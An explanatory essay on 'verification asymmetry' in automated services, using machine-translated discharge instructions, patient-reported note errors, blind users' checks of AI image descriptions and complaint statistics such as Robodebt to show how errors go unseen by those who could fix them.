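# Verification asymmetry in automated services: when the people who can see an error cannot correct it

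## What verification asymmetry is

Verification asymmetry occurs in an automated service when the people who can detect an error have no authority to correct it, and the people who have that authority cannot detect it.

For example, an emergency physician may be sending home a patient who reads only Armenian. The physician types a few lines in English about medicines and follow-up, pastes them into a translation program and prints the result. Nobody on the shift reads Armenian. If a line has come out as nonsense, the patient will probably notice but cannot reissue the instructions, and the physician, who could reissue them in a minute, has no reason to think anything is wrong.

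Clinicians do use free translation software for written patient instructions. Breena Taira, an emergency medicine professor at UCLA Health, told The Verge in *Google Translate still isn't good enough for medical instructions* that hospitals that pay for telephone interpreters often have no way to get written text translated, so well-meaning doctors turn to free software. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) tested the translations patients would receive. They picked 20 instructions that staff in their own department often type by hand and ran each one through Google Translate into seven languages. They recruited 20 native speakers who also read English, excluding health workers, interpreters and linguists because they wanted ordinary readers. Each volunteer read the 20 translations in their language and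 explained aloud, in English, what each one meant. The outcome was whether each translation kept the original intent.

The meaning survived translation in 330 of 400 readings, or 82.5 percent. Spanish did best at 94 percent, followed by Tagalog (90), Korean (82.5), Chinese (81.7), Vietnamese (77.5), Farsi (67.5) and Armenian (55). In one Armenian sentence about treating pain, "ibuprofen" became "anti-tank missile." In Chinese, the blood thinner Coumadin became soybean, so a patient with too much of the drug in their blood would have read an instruction to stop taking soybean. The script on the first Farsi worksheet ran left to right, and the volunteer could not read it at all, but a clinician who knows no Farsi could easily have handed it to a patient.

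Only two people judged the Armenian translations, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 55 percent figure runs from 38 to 71 percent. The volunteers had lived in the United States for more than 20 years on average, and Taira and colleagues suspect that recent immigrants would have understood less.

The readings also date from 2019 and early 2020, and the software has improved greatly since. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had physicians and interpreters grade 100 Spanish translations by the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5. The graders questioned one, over the word for "concussion", but accepted it on review. Less common languages have lagged. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) ran real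 instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital through a Microsoft translation model. They found errors that could affect care in 7 percent of the Spanish passages, the same share as for professional translators, and in 92 percent of the Somali ones, compared with 13 percent for professionals. Models stronger than either are now on the market. Better software makes errors rarer, but a physician who doesn't read Armenian still cannot tell a good sheet from a bad one without some added check.

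### Two questions to ask of each party

Verification asymmetry depends on whether each person involved can detect an error and whether they can correct it. A person can detect an error if they have grounds to believe that a particular output is wrong, whether or not they can prove it. They can correct it if they have the power to stop, replace or change the output so that the change takes effect. This gives four possible combinations.

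| Can they detect it? | Can they correct it? | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A driver whose navigation app points down a closed road sees the barrier and turns round |
| Yes | No | A bank customer finds a card payment on their statement that they never made |
| No | Yes | A clerk at the bank, who could reverse that payment, sees an ordinary completed transaction |
| No | No | A motorist fills up at a pump that delivers slightly less fuel than the display shows |

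The customer and the clerk are looking at the same payment. One of them knows and the other can act. That is most of verification asymmetry, but not all of it. The condition has three requirements:

1. **Detection on one side.** Someone has grounds to believe that the output is wrong. Usually this is the affected person: the patient, claimant, speaker or signer who bears the consequences.
2. **Authority on the other.** Someone else can correct the output but cannot detect the error. Usually this is the deploying institution: the hospital, insurer, court or agency that uses the system and answers for its results.
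3. **No reliable channel between them.** Nothing carries what the first party knows to the second in time to matter and in a form the second will act on.

The last point doesn't normally apply to the bank, because a customer can dispute a payment and someone will look into it. A telephone number on a discharge sheet helps the Armenian-speaking patient much less if whoever answers speaks only English. Taira and colleagues recommend giving the patient the English text, having an interpreter translate it aloud, and asking the patient to repeat it back while the interpreter is still on the line, which gives the patient a way to raise problems. *Machine Translation for Sign Languages* (2026) similarly calls for clear routes for deaf users to complain, obtain redress or opt out when an AI tool causes harm or misunderstanding.

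Many automated services fail the first requirement because the affected person cannot see the error. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), a proposal for making AI answers easier to check, points out that individuals usually lack the audit functions that institutions maintain. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax obligation often cannot tell when the answer is wrong. This is a serious problem, but it is different from verification asymmetry, and a complaints line would not solve it.

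### Neighbouring ideas

The phrase "verification asymmetry" has no agreed origin, and several writers use it, or something close to it, for other things. The best-known similar term is "asymmetry of verification", which the AI researcher Jason Wei set out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Wei argues that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but testing it would take years. The difference in difficulty can also change, since an answer key makes a competition maths problem trivial to check. Wei derives a "verifier's law" from this, which states that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is.

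Wei compares two jobs, solving and checking, while verification asymmetry as defined here compares two parties, those who can see an error and those who can correct it. In the discharge sheet example, someone fluent in both languages could probably check the Armenian faster than they could write it, so the task looks favourable in Wei's terms. But in the emergency department the translation still can't be checked and corrected, because the only person who can read it is the patient, who did not write the English and cannot change the Armenian.

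Wei's idea resembles an older one in computer science. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025) describes verifiable computation, in which a weak computer sends a heavy calculation to a powerful but untrusted machine and gets back a short proof that takes little computation to check. The side that checks the proof can detect an error and also has the authority to reject the result.

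Other works use the phrase in different senses, none of which concerns who has the power to correct an error. *Variation in Verification* (2025) applies "verification asymmetry" to Wei's idea. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on a team of AI agents, uses it for the design choice of giving the checking agent one narrow claim to test instead of the whole problem. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) describes a "production–verification asymmetry" in science, where new papers arrive faster than researchers can assess them. Winter's *The Verification Asymmetry* is about how expertise lets a specialist audit a language model's output claim by claim on a familiar subject.

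Economists have studied a more closely related problem in credence goods, a category that Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, use the term for purchases in which an expert seller can judge better than the buyer what quality the buyer needs. A driver whose car runs again cannot tell whether it needed the new engine or a small adjustment. Sellers can therefore do too little, do too much, or charge for work they didn't do. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, describe a field experiment in which one patient with healthy teeth visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment.

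With a credence good, the seller has both the knowledge and the control, and the customer has neither. With verification asymmetry, the seller still has the control, but the customer has the knowledge. This difference affects which remedies work. Asking the mechanic to put the old part in the trunk works because the mechanic knows the truth and may be hiding it, whereas the physician with the Armenian printout is hiding nothing. Legal liability might push the hospital to find out more, but the standard argument for it assumes an expert who already knows what the customer needs. One service can also have both problems. A patient may be unable to judge the diagnosis on a discharge sheet but able to see that "anti-tank missile" is wrong.

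An error that nobody present can detect falls outside the definition of verification asymmetry. In 2019, Elaine Khoong and colleagues examined 100 sets of real discharge instructions, again translated with Google Translate. *Machine Translation & Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, in Physician's Weekly, reports that "hold the kidney medicine," which meant to stop taking it, became an instruction to keep the medication in Spanish and to keep taking it in Chinese. Khoong told Reuters, in *Google Translate mostly accurate in test with patient instructions*, that the drug could have worsened kidneys that were already failing to keep up. The Chinese sentence was clear and sensible, so the patient had no error to report, and the physician could not read it. The researchers caught the mistake only because they paid bilingual translators to turn the text back into English. A reporting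 channel would not have helped. Because the same software also produces errors that fit the definition, in the same kind of document, verification asymmetry is a property of a particular error and the people around it, not of a whole system.

### What automation changes

Verification asymmetry is much older than AI. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court considered what a state owes people whose welfare payments it intends to stop. Recipients often knew facts about their own lives that the officials did not, and they could object in writing. But according to lecture slides from Columbia University, the Court reasoned that most recipients could neither prepare a suitable written case nor afford someone to do it for them, so they had to be able to speak to the person deciding.

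Automation without modern AI can also produce verification asymmetry. Michigan used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud, and according to the online magazine Psyche, roughly 85 percent of the accusations between 2013 and 2015 were false. The accused generally knew whether they had lied.

Automation lets a single error affect many more people. A caseworker's mistakes reach a few hundred people at most, while a coding error in an automated system can reach anywhere from several thousand to millions, according to a Common Dreams article that draws on a report by the advocacy group TechTonic Justice. The number of people able to investigate those errors does not grow to match. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which the work done by AI agents expands with computing power while human oversight stays bounded. In that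 model, the share of work that anyone can verify falls towards zero over an unlimited horizon, but nobody has measured this in a hospital or a benefits office. An error that repeats a thousand times also has a thousand potential witnesses, and one repair can fix it for all of them, provided that their reports end up in the same place.

Automation can also remove the staff who understood both sides of a conversation. A bilingual nurse or an interpreter knows what the doctor meant and what the patient heard, and can stop the conversation when the two differ. De Meulder, writing in the journal *Language and Law* in 2025, recounts meeting someone who feared that merely saying AI could replace interpreters might lead governments to abandon interpreting services for something cheaper. *Machine Translation for Sign Languages* warns of a two-tier system, with human interpreters for some deaf people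 and inadequate tools for the rest. Both are feared outcomes rather than documented ones. US health rules, however, require a qualified human to review a machine translation when accuracy is essential or the text is critical to a patient's rights, according to *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services* in the National Law Review.

In the discharge case, though, there was often no such person to remove. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 8 percent of patients who preferred a language other than English received instructions in it. The usual alternative to a machine translation is a sheet in English that the patient cannot read. Machine translation gives the patient readable instructions, but the physician cannot vouch for them as they could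 for the English. For many patients this is still a good trade, and Khoong told Reuters that imperfect written instructions were better than none.

The last change concerns fluency. Clumsy grammar used to be a rough warning that a text might be unreliable, and *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* argues that polish is becoming a less useful signal now that it is so easy to produce. Fluency was a weak signal even in Taira's results. Volunteers scored the Korean and Armenian translations almost equally for fluency, at 3.8 and 3.7 out of 5, yet the meaning survived in 82.5 percent of the Korean readings and 55 percent of the Armenian.

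A London trial found something similar with Bengali. Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues (2026), in *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, randomly gave 123 people either a professional or a Google translation of a booklet about treatment for myeloma, a blood cancer. An independent assessment found 11 meaning-changing errors in the machine version and one in the professional version. Readers of the two versions did not differ detectably in how clear they found the language. This result needs caution because only about 16 percent of all readers correctly answered two basic questions about the treatment's main goal and whether it could cure the disease. The booklet may have been too hard to understand for readers to notice the difference in translation quality.

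## Which errors an affected person can detect

Affected people cannot always tell that an output is wrong, because noticing an error depends largely on what they know independently of the output. Anyone who reads Armenian would notice that "anti-tank missile" is wrong in a line about painkillers, but readers of the machine-translated Bengali booklet found it about as clear as the professional translation.

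### What affected people know

Affected people tend to know three things better than the institution does: the facts of their own lives, their own language, and their own bodies, including how they feel and their medical history. Facts about their lives are the easiest to use. Someone accused of claiming benefits while employed knows whether they had a job, and an employer can confirm it. People can be just as certain of what they felt in their bodies, but others have a harder time confirming it. For example, a patient who felt faint in the clinic cannot prove it a week later.

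Knowing the language of a translation is only a limited help in detecting errors, because a reader can judge whether a sentence makes sense without knowing whether it matches the original. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C. The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find a lost item. Each visitor saw four Spanish messages with English translations, two of which contained errors. They rated each translation, then chose which of two photographs matched the message. In one message, the woman wrote that she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages. The translation told the reader to "write" them, which suggested the photograph of sticky notes instead of the correct one, of a decorated floor.

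Visitors with strong Spanish noticed every kind of error. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but missed wrong meanings. Those with no Spanish missed both, although other English speakers had spotted the clumsy sentences when the researchers tested them beforehand. Only 36 visitors had strong Spanish and 63 had none, and nothing was at stake, so the exact pattern may not hold in a hospital. Xiao and colleagues also found that people without good Spanish relied on the translations more because they didn't know what else to do than because they were confident in them. After losing a point to a wrong translation, many tried comparing the English with the Spanish, without much success.

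A patient with a translated discharge sheet, like a visitor who speaks no Spanish, can do little to check the translation against the original, but the patient also knows something about the illness.

### One instruction, four errors

Some errors take more of this knowledge to notice than others. One instruction in Khoong's study tells a patient to "hold" a kidney medicine, meaning stop taking it, until they have spoken to their kidney doctor. The table shows four ways a translation could get this wrong. The last is an error Google Translate made in Chinese, and the other three are invented.

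| Kind of error | What the patient reads | What the patient needs in order to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Absurdity | Hug the kidney medicine until you have spoken to your kidney doctor | Command of the language |
| Contradiction of a known fact | Stop the insulin until you have spoken to your kidney doctor (the patient has never used insulin) | Knowledge of their own prescriptions |
| Omission | Speak to your kidney doctor | A reason to expect an instruction about the medicine |
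| Plausible falsehood | Keep taking the kidney medicine until you have spoken to your kidney doctor | The English original, or prior knowledge of the drug |

Absurd errors are the easiest to notice, but people sometimes follow them anyway. "Once" means eleven in Spanish, and *Accuracy of computer-generated, spanish-language medicine labels*, a summary on the US government patient safety site AHRQ PSNet, gives the example of "once a day" becoming "eleven times per day." ABC7 Chicago's *Computer-translated Rx labels often have errors* (2010) describes a Spanish-speaking man who should have taken his two blood pressure medicines once a day but took 11. Pharmacy programs were crude then, but a patient who trusts a printed label over their own judgement could make the same mistake today.

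Omissions are harder to detect because they leave nothing on the page to question. If a translation leaves out the instruction to stop a medicine, the patient will notice only if someone has already mentioned it. In Physician's Weekly, Khoong advised that patients read the translation before they leave and also hear the instructions spoken, so that they have two versions to compare.

Patients are most likely to miss the plausible error, because the instruction still names the right medicine and ends with sensible advice to see the kidney doctor. An English speaker given the original sheet would have been safer. According to Laura Kurtzman of the University of California, San Francisco, most of the potentially harmful translations in Khoong's study came from grammar or typing errors in the English text, which an English reader would have understood correctly.

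Undetectable errors aren't necessarily more harmful. The man who took 11 pills could have died from following an absurd instruction. But if patients query the strange instructions and follow the ones that seem sensible, the errors they act on will be disproportionately the plausible ones. Automated checks can have a similar weakness. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025), a review of the field, describes an experiment in which physicians used tools that estimate translation quality. The tools generally helped them decide when to rely on a translation, but missed the most clinically severe errors.

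Whether a person can detect an error also depends on what they already know. A patient whose doctor stopped the same drug last year for the same reason could see that "keep taking" contradicts a known fact. People can acquire such knowledge, sometimes with AI. A December 2025 commentary from the National Academy of Medicine describes a woman whose medicine for restless legs was making her symptoms worse. Through an online patient group, she found newer guidelines that no longer recommended it as a first choice. She used GPT-4o to condense them to one page, which she sent to her doctor, who agreed to taper her off the drug. The error was an outdated prescription rather than an automated output, but the case shows how a patient who only feels that something is wrong can find a reason her doctor will act on. The commentary also warns that patients can mistake an AI system's fluency for accuracy,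 so a tool that helps them detect one error may also give them plausible but false information.

### Patients reading their own notes

The best evidence on which errors patients notice comes from notes that clinicians wrote about them well before AI tools began drafting such notes. OpenNotes, a US initiative, encourages health systems to let patients read these notes online. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of patients at three health systems that had shared notes for up to seven years. Of the 136,815 people invited in 2017, 29,656 replied, and 22,889 of those had read at least one note in the past year and answered the questions about mistakes.

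Among those readers, 4,830 people, or 21.1 percent, said they had found a mistake, not counting misspellings. Another 13 percent weren't sure. Of those who reported a mistake, 42.3 percent considered their worst one serious. The 480 who considered it very serious were about 2 percent of all the readers.

Bell and colleagues sorted 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes by type. Errors in diagnoses were the most common (27.5 percent), followed by medical history (23.9), medicines or allergies (14.0) and tests or procedures (8.4). In 6.5 percent, the note contained another patient's information, and in 3.4 percent, left and right were confused.

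Many of the examples contradict something the patient plainly knew. A pianist who had seen a doctor about hand pain read that they had reported none. Another patient found the wrong eye listed for an upcoming operation. Some errors were absurd, such as a reference to a woman's left testicle, and some were dangerous omissions, such as an allergy that had already caused anaphylaxis. At least one patient also caught a plausible error, in a summary of a pathology report that listed two lymph nodes with cancer. Like an English speaker with the discharge sheet, this patient could see the original, and knew there were three. The physician had read only the summary, and the correction changed the treatment.

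The 21.1 percent is a share of patients, not of errors. The researchers did not check the notes against what had happened, so they could not tell how many reported mistakes were real or how many real ones the patients missed. Only about a fifth of the people invited replied, and those analyzed were 80 percent white and mostly well educated. Other surveys have produced quite different figures. In *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, 26 of 210 patients (12.4 percent) reported errors. In *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, a national survey in Sweden, 51 percent of mental health patients reported an error and 35 percent an omission. Omissions may be rarer than errors, or just harder to notice.

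Detection also varied between patients. People who had read four or more notes were three times as likely to report a serious mistake as those who had read one, and people in fair or poor health were nearly twice as likely as healthier ones. Those with a high school education or less were 43 percent less likely to report one than people with a four-year degree. People who spoke a language other than English or Spanish at home were less likely to do so than English speakers, by a similar margin. Both groups probably noticed fewer mistakes, or were less sure that what they had noticed was a mistake, since their notes are unlikely to have been that much more accurate.

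In an earlier pilot at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, patients could use an online form to report problems in their notes. Clinicians judged 64 percent of the possible mistakes to be definite or possible safety concerns, and 57 percent of the cases they confirmed with patients led to a change in the record or in care, according to Health Data Management's *OpenNotes online reporting tool enhances patient engagement, safety*. The reports came from a self-selected group, since most people who read their notes sent no feedback, according to AHRQ PSNet's *A patient feedback reporting tool for OpenNotes*.

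Even people who find a serious mistake often do not report it. About half of the patients and families who found one told anyone at the health system, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Speaking up about patient-perceived serious visit note errors* (2021). In the Swedish survey, around four in ten people who found an error or omission did nothing about it.

People who report an error can't be sure that anyone will read the report. Between 2015 and 2021, patients in the Swedish region of Uppsala could attach comments to their notes, and staff saw a symbol in the record when a patient had shared one. Hagström, Kharko and Hägglund (2026), in *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records*, analysed 1,655 of these comments and found that 590 disputed or corrected the record or pointed out something missing. One patient explained that the problem was in the left foot, not the right. Some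 patients greeted their doctor by name, evidently expecting the doctor to read the message, but staff had no legal duty to read any of the comments. Hagström and colleagues could not see the notes, so nobody knows how many of the 590 comments were correct. The function disappeared in 2021, when the national portal's software changed, and has not returned.

### Blind people checking AI descriptions

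A patient reading a note was present at the appointment, but a blind person who asks an app to describe a photograph often has nothing to compare the answer with and has to find something. For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people about how they do this. All but one were totally blind, and all regularly used apps that read text aloud or describe what a phone's camera captures.

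Some errors were obvious, as when an app described a participant's cat as a rattlesnake. Another participant recognized an error because they knew their local bar did not stock the tequila brands an app had listed. Omissions were harder to detect. Microsoft's Seeing AI read out the questions on paper forms without mentioning the checkboxes or the blanks for answers. It also read "10/01" on a work document as October 1st when the date was January 10th, and a listener who cannot see the original has no reason to doubt that date.

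Participants checked the apps' answers in many ways. They felt packages and shook cans. They tried new apps on familiar things to learn which mistakes to expect, and they asked sighted people when accuracy mattered or when someone was nearby. One participant used Be My AI, which runs on an OpenAI model, to read the extension number on a work phone, then dialled the number to see whether the phone would ring. The call went to the school counsellor. But checking takes time and doesn't always give a clear answer. One person photographed a room with two apps and still didn't know whether the object in it was a clock or a hat.

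The tools meant to help are often visual. Developers commonly explain an image system's answer with a heatmap, which colours the parts of the picture that influenced the answer and is useless to someone who cannot see the picture. Participants also couldn't tell whether a mistake came from the software or from a badly aimed camera. Seeing AI announces which edge of a page is in view, but the user has to work out which way to move the phone and how far. Participants disagreed about confidence scores. Some thought a low score would save them time, while one pointed out that the software has no original to check its accuracy against.

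One participant photographed themselves on a nature trail, and Be My AI described their white cane as a hiking pole. The participant knew what the object was, but when they asked whether it might be a white cane, the app still called it a hiking pole. The participant with the wrong extension number got an apology from the same app and believed that such corrections improve it, although Alharbi and colleagues caution that this is not always so. Participants said Seeing AI gave them no way to reply.

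These interviews don't show how many errors people miss, because nobody can report an error they never noticed. Hong and Kacorri (2024) measured this directly in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*. They had 12 blind and low-vision people identify 15 grocery items twice each, using a recognition app built for the experiment. The app was right 76 percent of the time. Participants caught on average 49 percent of its errors, and they did not do significantly better on the second round. Products that feel alike, such as Coke and Diet Coke, caused much of the difficulty.

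Before the test, the same people discussed the apps they used in daily life, and in half of the cases they said errors were not difficult to spot. The experiment is small and its recognition model is basic by current standards. Newer models will make fewer mistakes, but people will still be unable to tell a can of Coke from a can of Diet Coke by touch.

*Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a paper on 3D modelling for blind makers, uses "verification asymmetry" in another sense, to mean the difficulty of detecting errors without sight. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) proposes showing people several AI descriptions of the same image, which can help them detect more errors. If the descriptions conflict, users have reason to suspect an error without seeing the image, though they still won't know which description is right.

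### When the affected person is wrong

Affected people make mistakes too, and some have reasons to dispute a record that is accurate. *Provider and information technology operations staff perspectives* cites research in which patients' own accounts were about 90 percent accurate, compared with 80 percent for their electronic records, so patients were still wrong about one time in ten. A patient might also want a note about drug use or missed appointments removed even if it is true. In Uppsala, one patient insisted that notes from a psychiatric emergency visit were full of mistakes and denied being anywhere near suicidal. The patient may well have been right, but no clinician could safely delete the entry on the patient's word alone.

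A person who reports an error may be self-interested, but the report can justify a check without proving the error. A patient who says the problem is in the left foot does not need to be trustworthy, because someone can examine the foot. Self-interest is a reason to seek other evidence before changing a record, but a poor reason to skip the check.

Some claims are much harder to check than others. Several patients in the OpenNotes survey said that their notes described examinations or conversations that never took place, and there is rarely a recording to check against. Such claims can be correct. Bell and colleagues cite a study that compared physicians' notes with audio recordings of visits by trained actors posing as patients and found that some of what the notes described had not happened. Checking also takes staff time, so the case for it is weaker if most reports are unfounded.

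The premise therefore holds in a limited form. Affected people can often give an institution good reason to check an output that conflicts with something they know first-hand, and people with more education, more practice or access to the original can do this more often. But institutions cannot rely on them to notice an output that is wrong but fits everything they know. If a hospital receives no complaints about its Armenian discharge sheets, the sheets may be accurate, or they may contain errors that seem plausible to patients.

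## What an institution can learn from its own records

A hospital that receives no complaints about its Armenian discharge sheets may still have a log from its translation program showing how many sheets the program produced, how long each took and what each cost. Such a log is an output record, which shows what a system did but not whether the result was right. The hospital will also count complaints, and an insurer or benefits agency will count appeals.

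None of these figures measures correctness. A sheet that turns "ibuprofen" into "anti-tank missile" takes as long to produce as a correct one, costs the same, and is also counted as a completed translation. Time and cost can improve when a service gets worse, since an interpreting session ends early if the patient gives up trying to explain. Complaints and appeals can reveal errors, but only those that somebody noticed and decided to pursue.

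More detailed records don't necessarily help. Rastall, a neurologist, explains in *AI on AI* why hospital records are a poor guide to misdiagnosis. When an emergency department recognizes a stroke, the patient's record contains a brain scan and the treatment that followed. When it mistakes a stroke for an inner ear disease, it often sends the patient home without a scan, and the record looks the same as that of someone who really had an ear problem. The hospital learns of the mistake only if the patient returns there and a physician notices the connection. Rastall contrasts this with a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program missed many cases, but doctors soon noticed because the patients deteriorated in front of them.

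### The arithmetic of complaints

The table shows how far complaints can understate the number of errors. All of its figures are illustrative.

| Stage | Assumption | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs issued | | 10,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 5% of all outputs | 500 |
| Errors the affected person notices | 60% of wrong outputs | 300 |
| Errors that lead to a complaint | 10% of those noticed | 30 |
| Complaints the institution upholds | Half | 15 |

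The institution upheld 15 complaints about 10,000 outputs, so its records show an error rate of 0.15 percent. The true rate is 5 percent, or 33 times as high. Most of the gap comes from the 200 errors that nobody noticed and the 270 that people noticed but did not complain about. The rest comes from 15 correct complaints that the institution rejected.

Now suppose the institution replaces its telephone line with a long form, and only 2 percent of the people who notice an error complete it. The institution receives six complaints, upholds three, and calculates an error rate of 0.03 percent. That is a fifth of the earlier rate, although the same 500 outputs are wrong. Rejecting more complaints would also lower the measured rate, and the institution often decides the complaints itself. An insurer's rate of overturned appeals has the same weakness.

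The assumption that 10 percent complain is realistic for at least one large service. Healthwatch's *A pain to complain* (2025) reports a poll of 2,650 adults in England who had recently experienced poor care from the National Health Service (NHS). Of these, 9 percent had made a formal complaint and 56 percent had done nothing. Everyone in the poll had noticed the poor care, so the 9 percent corresponds to the complaint stage in the table, although poor care is a broader category than a wrong output.

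That share can change a great deal. It was 39 percent in 2014, according to an article in HSJ, a health management journal. If nothing else had changed, a fall from 39 to 9 percent would have cut the visible error rate by more than three quarters, yet written complaints to the NHS reached a record high in 2024. More people may have received poor care, or the two polls may not be fully comparable. We can't tell from the number of complaints alone whether care got better or worse.

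Poor handling of complaints can also reduce their number. Healthwatch found that 34 percent of the people who did not complain believed the NHS would not use their complaint to improve services, and 33 percent thought the organization would not respond effectively. An institution that ignores complaints may therefore mistake a fall in their number for progress.

One defence of making complaints harder is that it discourages weak ones. The British government gave this as one reason for introducing employment tribunal fees in 2013, which came to as much as £1,200 for a single claimant. The UK Supreme Court struck the fees down in *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), after evidence of a "dramatic and persistent fall" in claims. If the fees had mainly deterred weak claims, the remaining ones should have succeeded more often. But *Employment fees*, an article by two barristers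 in New Law Journal, points out that the success rate barely changed even though the number of claims fell by almost 80 percent. These legal claims did not involve automation, but an employer that judged its conduct by the number of claims against it would have appeared to improve greatly without changing anything.

An Australian minister used a complaint rate in this way to defend an automated system. Centrelink, the country's welfare agency, compared the incomes people reported with tax office records and wrote to those whose figures differed. Critics later called the scheme Robodebt. After the scheme's first six months, the minister, Porter, in *Centrelink Debt*, told reporters that 169,000 completed reviews had produced only 276 complaints, a rate of 0.16 percent, and asked how much better a system could be.

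In the same interview, Porter said that 20 percent of the reviews had ended without a debt, generally because the person had explained the discrepancy online. That is about 33,800 people, more than 120 times the number who complained. Another minister, Alan Tudge, denied that this amounted to a 20 percent error rate and told SBS, an Australian broadcaster, that it was "the system working as intended." Tudge had a point, because a letter asking about a discrepancy is not yet a wrong decision. But Porter also treated the other 80 percent of cases, where Centrelink did raise a debt, as proof that the agency's information was correct. Those debts were themselves outputs of the system, so counting them doesn't distinguish people who owed the money from people who failed to show that they didn't.

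### How much one complaint tells the institution

Institutions reasonably worry that many complaints are unfounded. In the example, 9,500 people received a correct output. If 1 percent of them complain anyway, because they misread or disliked it, the institution gets 95 unfounded complaints along with the 30 sound ones. Only 24 percent of the 125 complaints are then about real errors. Staff who find that about three in four complaints are unfounded may start to assume that the next one is too.

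A 24 percent chance of error is still almost five times the 5 percent chance for an output picked at random, because 6 percent of the people with wrong outputs complain (30 of 500), compared with 1 percent of the people with correct ones. Complaints are therefore worth checking, even though they are weak evidence. Staff who check all 125 complaints will find 30 errors, while staff who check 125 random outputs will find about six. Random checks are useful for estimating how common errors are overall.

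The institution learns much less when someone does not complain. Of the 9,875 people who stay silent, 470 (4.8 percent) have a wrong output, only slightly below the 5 percent rate among everyone.

Complaints can also support each other. Suppose a hospital gives two patients the same translated sentence and both independently complain about it. On the same assumptions, the chance that the sentence is wrong rises to about 65 percent. A hospital that files each complaint under the patient's name may never notice that the two concern the same sentence.

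All this depends on how often people complain about correct outputs. If they did so 6 percent of the time, the same rate as for wrong outputs, there would be 570 unfounded complaints. Only 5 percent of all complaints would then be valid, which is also the share of all outputs that are wrong, so the institution could learn nothing from a complaint about whether an output was wrong. Some real reports, such as those from patients in the Boston pilot, are much more reliable.

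Making complaints harder to file doesn't necessarily raise the share that are sound. Suppose 30 people have sound complaints and 95 have unfounded ones. If a long form deters four fifths of each group, the institution receives 6 sound complaints and 19 unfounded ones. The sound share is still 24 percent, but the institution has lost 24 reports of real errors.

### When only positive results get a second look

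In some services, staff follow up one kind of result and not the other. *The Unverified Negatives*, an essay by dgdalisay, describes how this happens in community screening for tuberculosis. AI software scores a chest X-ray. If the score is above a threshold, a health worker collects a sputum sample for a laboratory test to confirm or rule out the disease. If the score is below the threshold and the person has no symptoms, no known contact with tuberculosis and no HIV infection, they go home without a test. A study of four regions of the Philippines over three years counted 40,486 people with a clear X-ray result and no symptoms who received no confirmatory test.

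A screening programme like this can calculate how many of its alarms were false, but not how many cases it missed. Suppose the software flags 500 people and the laboratory confirms tuberculosis in 80. The programme's records will be the same whether the people it cleared include 20 cases or 200. A missed patient may turn up at a clinic with advanced disease, but nothing will connect the illness to the earlier X-ray. If the software gets worse, missed cases will increase and nothing in the records will show why.

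The essay argues that standard oversight cannot find these errors, but its own remedy is to test a sample of the people the software clears. Programmes could therefore find the errors if they used some of their tests this way. Test cartridges are scarce, and testing everyone would defeat the purpose of screening. Programmes have some idea of the software's accuracy because researchers compared it with radiologists on tens of thousands of X-rays before it was widely used, but they lack a measurement for the people they now screen.

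Someone with silent tuberculosis cannot detect the error either, so these cases are not examples of verification asymmetry. But the same gap exists in services where the affected person knows about the error. A benefits agency that reviews only the claims it pays will find overpayments but learn nothing about the eligible people it turned away, many of whom could have explained what was wrong.

### Whether the institution has looked

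The second premise of verification asymmetry is that the institution cannot detect the error. Sometimes this is true. If an AI interpreter mistranslates a conversation that nobody recorded, and only the patient understood both languages, the hospital has nothing to check afterwards. More often the evidence exists but nobody has examined it, as with an Armenian sheet that the hospital could send to a translator. In other cases, the institution has a reason not to examine the evidence, because finding errors would cost it money or embarrass it.

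Hospitals often have evidence of harm that is missing from their reporting systems. The inspector general of the US health department asked hospitals about 266 cases its reviewers had identified in which care had harmed a Medicare patient. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), 49 percent of these events were missing from the incident reporting or surveillance systems of the 154 hospitals that replied. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* explains that staff often did not regard the events as harm, or said that recording them was not standard practice. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did record. The report covers patients who left hospital in 2018 and concerns care in general rather than AI, but it shows that an incident log may be empty because incidents are defined narrowly. Hospitals can improve,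 since the same office found in 2012 that they missed 86 percent of events, according to TechTarget.

The evidence on AI looks more encouraging, though the figures include hospitals that checked only some of their models. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) reports that 82 percent of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 evaluated it for accuracy and 79 percent monitored it after introducing it. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, notes that fewer hospitals did so for all or most of their models.

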